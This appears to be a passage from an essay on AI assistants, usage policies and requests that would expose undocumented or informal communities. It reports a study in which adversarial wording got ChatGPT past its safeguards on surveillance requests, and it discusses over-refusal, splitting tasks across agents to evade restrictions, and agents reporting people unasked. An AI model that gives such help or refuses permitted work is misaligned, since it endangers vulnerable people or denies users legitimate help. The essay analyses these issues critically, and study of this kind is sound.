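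The safeguards in the top two rows also leave officials with the least information, so the timing of deletion matters. A cash programme could keep applicants' phone records until it has made the last payment and settled any appeals, then destroy them on a date fixed in law unless the legislature votes to keep them. It could not then study the families years later. New York's law worked similarly, and its deadline fell twenty days before the new president took office.

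## How an AI assistant should handle requests that would expose such groups

AI companies restrict how customers may use AI assistants, which are general-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. They also train the models to refuse some requests. Some versions, called agents, can also search files, fill in forms and send messages. A company's usage policy affects whether a landlord or a tax inspector can use an assistant to look for people, though the company can change that policy quickly.

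### What the companies forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers to compile, monitor or share other people's private information without authorisation. Customers also may not use the models to profile individuals or infer sensitive attributes about them. The policies don't list those attributes, but they presumably include immigration status and ethnicity. Police and intelligence agencies need OpenAI's approval to use the models for their work. A person must review high-stakes actions in areas such as housing, credit and migration.

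Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* tells customers not to track people's activities or movements without notice or consent, and not to build profiles around protected or sensitive characteristics. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* also forbids tracking people without their consent. Its rule on personal data is narrower, because its example is using data without "legally-required consent", which doesn't cover people whose data can legally be used without consent.

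Most of this language concerns individuals. A map of the districts with the most unlicensed kitchens doesn't have to contain private information about anyone, so a customer could argue that the privacy rules don't apply to it. An older Anthropic policy came closer to covering such maps, since it barred businesses from gathering information "on an individual or group" to track or target them. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is a set of red lines in its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. The red lines rule out "persecution or mass surveillance" and "targeted or scaled exclusion". They should cover a campaign against an ethnic minority, but it is much less clear whether they cover a city's list of streets for licensing raids.

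OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* lists a European ban on using biometric data, such as faces, to infer someone's race or political opinions. The ban doesn't cover a landlord who guesses at immigration status from surnames and rent payments, because those aren't biometric data.

The Model Spec also has a privacy rule that no customer can switch off. In the 2025 version, a model must not give out private information about people "even if the information is available somewhere online", which is similar to the U.S. Supreme Court's reasoning about rap sheets. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants the home addresses of a company's staff in order to propose a business partnership. The model should decline and suggest a better way to make the proposal. But it should readily list estate agents in a Texas town, because they advertise for customers.

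OpenAI makes an exception for material the user supplies. If someone uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers, the model should make it. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the information, so reformatting it adds little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single file but less sound for record linkage. A landlord who already has a rent ledger and a list of phone numbers may still learn something new and damaging when software matches them. The 2025 text forbids the model from inferring missing sensitive content, which should rule out guessing a tenant's status, but it also lists "classifying" as a permitted task.

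On 29 October 2026 OpenAI published a revised Model Spec, which OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says is reorganised around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, which gives a model a reason to consider tenants who aren't part of the conversation.

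Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions of the spec and found the red lines unchanged. The new version puts more emphasis on protecting private personal information through rules that customers can't override. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. Requests that would expose an informal community are often difficult, because the person asking may have a good reason and the harm may fall on people nobody has named.

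### When governments want the rules changed

Police and immigration agencies have objected to such limits. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* quotes an Anthropic policy that barred customers from tracking a person's location or communications without consent, and reports complaints from the FBI, the Secret Service and ICE that the policy hindered their work. Shortly before those complaints became public, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* simplified the wording on law enforcement but kept the restrictions on surveillance, tracking and profiling.

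In February 2026 the US defence department demanded that Anthropic drop its bans on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, the department declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI, which made its own agreement with the department, also bans mass domestic surveillance, even by government customers whose use of its models it has approved. Neither company's rule would necessarily stop a search for undocumented workers, since an agency could describe it as immigration enforcement aimed at particular people. The same argument came up over ELITE, the map on ICE officers' phones.

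In October 2025, OpenAI reported banning an account apparently linked to the Chinese government. Its user had wanted help writing a proposal for a system that would combine police records with information on the movements of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from western China, to warn of their travel. The user asked only for a document, with no names or working code, so out of context the request might have looked like ordinary office work. It was dangerous because of who would act on the proposal and what they would do to the travellers.

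A ban also comes after the fact, and it closes only one account. The same user can turn to another company's assistant or download a free model that nobody supervises, so it matters how often an assistant helps with such requests in the first place.

### What ChatGPT did when someone asked

For *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) worked with Nicholas Vincent to put 110 surveillance requests to ChatGPT's public website. Half were plain instructions that an ordinary user might type, and ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of these 55, or 60 per cent. The other 55 used adversarial wording meant to get round the model's safeguards, and 40 succeeded. When Hussain retried the 22 failed plain requests with a short adversarial addition, ChatGPT helped with eight of them.

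These rates don't show what share of all surveillance requests ChatGPT would grant, because Hussain developed the study's requests by trying them on ChatGPT and adjusting them, and didn't try to make them a representative sample. The plain and adversarial sets also covered different tasks, so the gap between 60 and 73 per cent doesn't measure the effect of the wording. Each request ran only once in each form, and a chatbot can give different answers to the same question, so some of the eight late successes might have come from simply asking again.

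One person scored every response. Two AI models scored them separately and agreed with that person 84.5 to 95.5 per cent of the time, so the scoring seems fairly consistent. The tests ended in May 2026, and OpenAI doesn't disclose which version the website was running, so the results can't show how ChatGPT behaves under the Model Spec published in October.

The set also includes tasks with legitimate uses, such as designing a security camera system, so some of the 33 responses arguably weren't failures. But others covered hidden monitoring or inferring private traits, and across both halves of the study, 11 of the 16 requests to infer such traits succeeded. Hussain also found responses in which ChatGPT first refused and then supplied much of what the user wanted, which a company that counts refusals would record as safety successes.

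One response is especially hard to judge. A plain request to find undocumented immigrants through immigration court dockets, the courts' lists of cases, got no substantive help. On the second attempt, with the adversarial addition, ChatGPT declined to identify anyone but supplied a method for producing anonymised totals from the dockets. Hussain scored this as non-compliance, yet described the method as a safer but "still operationally harmful" version of the request.

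Totals can expose a group, as the hazelnut pickers' phone traffic did, but the totals ChatGPT offered would not necessarily do so. Yearly figures for each state would help a legal aid charity decide where to hire lawyers. Daily figures for each courthouse could help a hostile group decide when to wait outside. ICE would gain little from them, because the federal government runs the immigration courts and already has the full lists. ChatGPT was right to refuse to identify people. Whether it should have offered the totals depends on how detailed they were. A reply limited to large areas and whole years would have been easy to defend.

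### Advice that exposes the person asking

An assistant can also put people in danger while trying to help them. Suppose the unpaid dishwasher asks how to recover three weeks' wages. Advice to report her employer to the police might be harmless for a citizen, but following it could bring her to the attention of immigration officers.

*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi et al., 2026) tests whether models notice such constraints. Its 400 short messages are based on reports by the UN and human rights groups, and are written as if by people in difficult situations in more than 80 regions. The messages never state the main obstacle, because people seldom explain what they live with every day. The model has to work it out and give advice the person can use. A stateless person, for example, may risk detention by going to the police.

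The team took the idea from the economist Amartya Sen, who distinguished between having a right on paper and being able to use it. An AI judge scored each reply from 1 to 5 on several measures, including how well the model understood the situation, whether the person could follow the advice, and how safe following it would be. All 15 models scored lower for their advice than for their understanding of people's situations, with an average drop of 0.81 points, or 24 per cent, and none averaged above 3.1 for safety.

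The newest OpenAI model in the test, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 4.41 for understanding and 4.76 for tone, but only 3.08 for safety. It was much better than GPT-5.5 at avoiding physical harm, such as injury or arrest, but only slightly better at avoiding punishment by a family, employer or community. A sympathetic tone may increase these risks by giving the user more reason to trust the advice.

On a sample of replies, the judge's scores closely matched those of people from the regions. But the scores rate written advice, and nobody tested what happens when someone follows it. The averages also cover topics from war to disability, so they can't show how often a model would tell an undocumented victim to go to the police.

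The dishwasher shouldn't have to reveal her immigration status to get a safe answer. An assistant could tell anyone with her question which agencies handle wage complaints, whether those agencies share names with immigration authorities, and how to reach a workers' centre before contacting any of them. A citizen who asks the same question can ignore the part about immigration. This also keeps her status out of the conversation record, which a court could demand or a hacker could steal.

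### What to weigh before helping

No company rule settles every request to find or describe a group. The cases in Turkey, Karnataka, Brazil and San José suggest seven things to consider:

- How finely does the output locate people? A regional total exposes them less than a list of streets.
- Who will act on it, and what can they do? A nurse and a demolition crew can use the same map.
- Does the user have legal authority, and can the people affected correct a mistake before it costs them anything?
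- What does the group want, as far as anyone can tell?
- Can someone undo the result? A city can cancel a fine, but nobody can recall a published map.
- What does the assistant add to what the user could already do?
- Would a less exposing answer serve the same purpose?

Much of the information ChatGPT gave in Hussain's study was probably already available, scattered across manuals and forums, but ChatGPT could combine it, adapt it to the user's situation and answer follow-up questions. That could help a landlord with a grudge a lot, though a skilled surveillance engineer might gain little from it. Hussain didn't compare ChatGPT with an ordinary web search, so the size of the gain is unknown.

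A strength on one of the seven considerations doesn't make up for a weakness on another. A badly inaccurate list can send police to the wrong homes even if they have legal authority to use it, and other readers can misuse a published map even if the person who made it meant well.

Giving only the detail a task needs is often the most useful approach because an assistant usually can't check who is asking. Suppose 1,000 people ask where to put water taps in an unplanned settlement, and ten of them secretly want to clear it. A list of every household would help those ten a great deal, so the assistant can instead give five tap positions, which meet the other 990 people's needs and reveal almost nothing that a satellite image doesn't already show.

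### Five requests

If a charity has satellite images of a settlement with 1,200 homes and wants to place five water points so that nobody has to walk far, an assistant should help. It can divide the area into 50-metre squares, count the roofs in each and choose positions that shorten the walk for the most homes. It doesn't need names, rents or anyone's immigration status, and it can suggest leaving these out of the charity's files. It should also suggest asking residents about the sites, since they know which path floods and which landlord would lock a tap. If the city is trying to clear the settlement, the charity should keep the working map private.

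If a landlord uploads a list of tenants and asks which of them are probably in the country illegally, the assistant should refuse to guess. Its answer would name people to someone who can evict them or threaten to report them, and the tenants would have little chance to dispute a guess they never saw. The guess would also be unreliable, because many citizens have the same surnames and also pay in cash. But the landlord may have a legitimate legal question. In England, landlords must check every adult tenant's right to rent, using documents or an official online service, whereas California generally forbids landlords to ask about immigration status. An assistant can explain the local rule and help the landlord apply it to everyone in the same way.

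Suppose a tax office wants to find traders who should have registered for sales tax. The office has the legal power to look, and a legislature set the threshold, so an assistant that refused would be substituting its own tax policy. The assistant can still help the office avoid what went wrong in Karnataka. If registration starts at 4 million rupees, the office could begin with traders whose payments exceed 5 million. At least a fifth of a trader's recorded payments would then have to be loans or family transfers for the flag to be wrong. The assistant could also draft a letter that asks traders what they sell before it mentions any sum. A request to add each trader's likely immigration status would be a different matter, because status has no bearing on whether someone owes sales tax.

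If a bank asks for help reviewing transfers its software has flagged as possible money laundering, an assistant should help, because the law requires such checks. It can give the innocent explanation alongside the suspicious one. If the pattern fits a savings group, the assistant can suggest that an employee ask the treasurer before the bank decides whether to file a report. It can work from account numbers alone until an employee decides that a case requires the customer's name. It shouldn't treat a customer's nationality as suspicious in itself or close an account without human review.

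A researcher might ask an AI assistant to help map small gold mines from satellite images. Small-scale miners often use mercury, which gets into fish that people downstream eat, so the researcher has a good reason to measure how much mining happens along each river. The assistant can help with the analysis, which requires exact positions. Publishing those positions is riskier, because soldiers, thieves and rival miners could use them to find the mines. Totals for each river basin would be enough for a study of pollution.

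### Where the rival views disagree

The main views on visibility would accept most of these answers for different reasons, but they would attach different conditions.

| Request | Leave people hard to find | Make people visible to serve them | Enforce the law equally | Let the community decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water points | Help, but keep the map private | Help | No objection | Help if residents agree |
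| Tenants' status | Refuse | Refuse | Help only with a check the law requires | Refuse |
| Unregistered traders | Leave small traders alone | Help if registration brings benefits | Help | Ask traders' associations first |
| Bank transfers | Do no more than the law requires | Help savings groups keep their accounts | Help | Let groups explain how they work |
| Small mines | Publish only totals for large areas | Share locations with health services | Give locations to the regulator | Depends on which community |

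People who value forbearance and advocates of equal enforcement disagree most about the traders. The former would want the assistant to steer the tax office away from people who earn little. The latter would reply that the legislature has already exempted small traders by setting a threshold, and that a chatbot should not set a higher one. The second argument is stronger as long as the office follows its own rules. The assistant can point out the likely effect on poor traders and suggest a gentler first step, but officials whom voters can hold responsible should make the choice.

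The mines pose a different difficulty because an Indigenous village may want precise locations so that it can expel miners from its land, while the miners may be poor families who don't want to be found. Community control can't settle this unless someone decides whose wishes count. A village that asks for a map of its own territory has a much better claim than an outsider who wants to publish one. Even so, the assistant could suggest that the village share the map only with an authority that will deal with the miners lawfully.

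Contextual integrity is easy to apply to the landlord, since tenants gave their details to rent a home. It is harder to apply to the bank, because customers know that banks check payments but may not expect software to misclassify a savings group as criminal.

### The case against refusing

A cautious assistant can do harm too. If it treated every map of an informal settlement as surveillance, the charity might place its taps badly or spend money on a consultant instead. Hussain measured how often ChatGPT gave too much help. A company that trained its model only to improve on that measure could end up with a model that refuses requests from nurses as well as landlords. A fair test would also include legitimate requests and count how many the model refused.

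Refusal can also be paternalistic. The Delhi vendors who enrolled in India's identity scheme wanted officials to recognise them. An assistant that refused to help a vendors' association list its members for a licensing campaign would be deciding for them that they were safer unseen. Mowshowitz quotes a passage from OpenAI's new Model Spec warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The landlord can't use this argument, because paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good, and refusing him protects his tenants.

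The objection about democracy is harder to answer. Nobody elected the managers of an AI company, yet their rules can make it harder for officials to carry out a law that voters support. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reflects a related worry. OpenAI wants its models to follow instructions within set limits "even when some people might disagree with the result", and not to pursue the company's mission on their own. A model that chose which laws to obey would give its maker a great deal of power.

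The reply is partly that refusing to help enforce a law isn't the same as overruling it. The tax office can still hire programmers, and ICE had ELITE without a chatbot's help. A company may decline to sell a service, much as a translator may decline a job. This reply gets weaker if officials come to depend on three or four companies that all refuse the same work. It also doesn't justify having a model secretly do a task badly, because officials then wouldn't know to object or go elsewhere.

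Claims of legal authority also need checking. The US tax agency sent ICE more than 47,000 addresses under an arrangement that an appeals court later found probably unlawful. An assistant that had pointed out that addresses were missing from ICE's requests would have been upholding the law Congress wrote. But a chatbot can't verify that a user is an official, let alone that a warrant exists. OpenAI requires agencies to get approval first, which leaves that decision to people who can read a contract and ask questions. However, outsiders may never learn what the company approved.

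An assistant can usually help with part of a request. The charity, the tax office, the bank and the researcher can all get useful work from an assistant that leaves out the most dangerous detail. It should say what it has left out, so that a user with a good reason can get it some other way.

### Requests in harmless pieces

A user who expects a refusal can divide the task into routine requests, such as code to tidy up addresses in one conversation, code to match two lists in a second, and a map in a third.

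Hussain's results suggest that ChatGPT was poor at detecting the danger of combined surveillance. It gave substantive help with 11 of the 12 requests that combined several kinds, the highest rate of any category, though 12 is a small sample. Each request contained the whole combination. A model that fails to detect the danger in a single request is unlikely to detect it when the parts are spread over several days.

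Within one conversation, the assistant can judge each step by what it completes. Matching the lists deserves the most attention, because it turns two ordinary files into knowledge about particular people. The 2025 Model Spec tells models never to ask about a user's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse, and a user could easily lie. But an assistant can ask how much detail the job requires, as a good programmer would. Totals for each block are enough to plan a bus route, for example, and the assistant has reason to be careful if a user insists on individual flat numbers.

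Only the company can see a pattern in requests spread across conversations or accounts. Looking for it would mean storing and comparing what millions of people ask, including undocumented people who want advice about their own situation. A government could then demand those records, as ICE demanded the names of people who had applied online for Chicago's identity card. The company could limit that risk by searching for accounts that show signs of large-scale profiling and deleting all other records on a fixed schedule, but it would miss some users who are careful to avoid showing those signs.

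An AI agent may, on its own, split a job among other agents, each of which sees only a harmless fragment. According to Mowshowitz, the new Model Spec forbids a model from getting around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. To follow that rule, the agent that assigns the work has to judge the whole job and pass on any restrictions with each part.

### Agents that notice something else

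An agent may come across informal activity that nobody asked it to look for. An agent sorting a restaurant's invoices might see that four dishwashers are paid in cash and aren't on the payroll. Another, renewing a building's insurance, might find that twelve people live in a basement meant for two.

An AI assistant should tell the user what matters for the job. The restaurant owner needs to know that unrecorded wages can make the accounts wrong, and the insurer may need the true number of residents. An honest assistant can't falsify a form to hide either fact. But it has no reason to speculate about anyone's immigration status. Writing "staff may be undocumented" in a file that an accountant, a lender and a software company can all open would create the kind of record the workers fear.

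Contacting the authorities unasked is a much bigger step. The 2025 Model Spec gives the example of a user frightened of someone waiting outside her home, and OpenAI considers it overstepping for the assistant to call the police itself. An agent has more reason to hold back when its only evidence is an invoice and the person at risk isn't the user. OpenAI's revision also weakened one protection. Mowshowitz found that users can now override the rule about controlling an agent's side effects.

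Forced labour is the hardest exception to leave to the user, because the user may be responsible for it. But automatic reports would mostly be wrong. Suppose AI agents keep the books for a million small businesses, of which 1,000 use forced labour. If the agents recognised 90 per cent of these and wrongly suspected 1 per cent of the others, they would send 900 correct reports and 9,990 mistaken ones. Each mistaken report could bring officers to a kitchen where undocumented staff were working willingly.

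An agent can at least stop doing the work that keeps someone trapped, such as adding invented debts to a worker's account, and tell the user why. Trained people should review any report first. OpenAI already reports apparent child sexual abuse material to a national centre in the United States. A wage ledger is much weaker evidence than an image, so a similar system for forced labour would need reviewers who know the trade and somewhere safe to send cases, such as Brazil's labour prosecutors.
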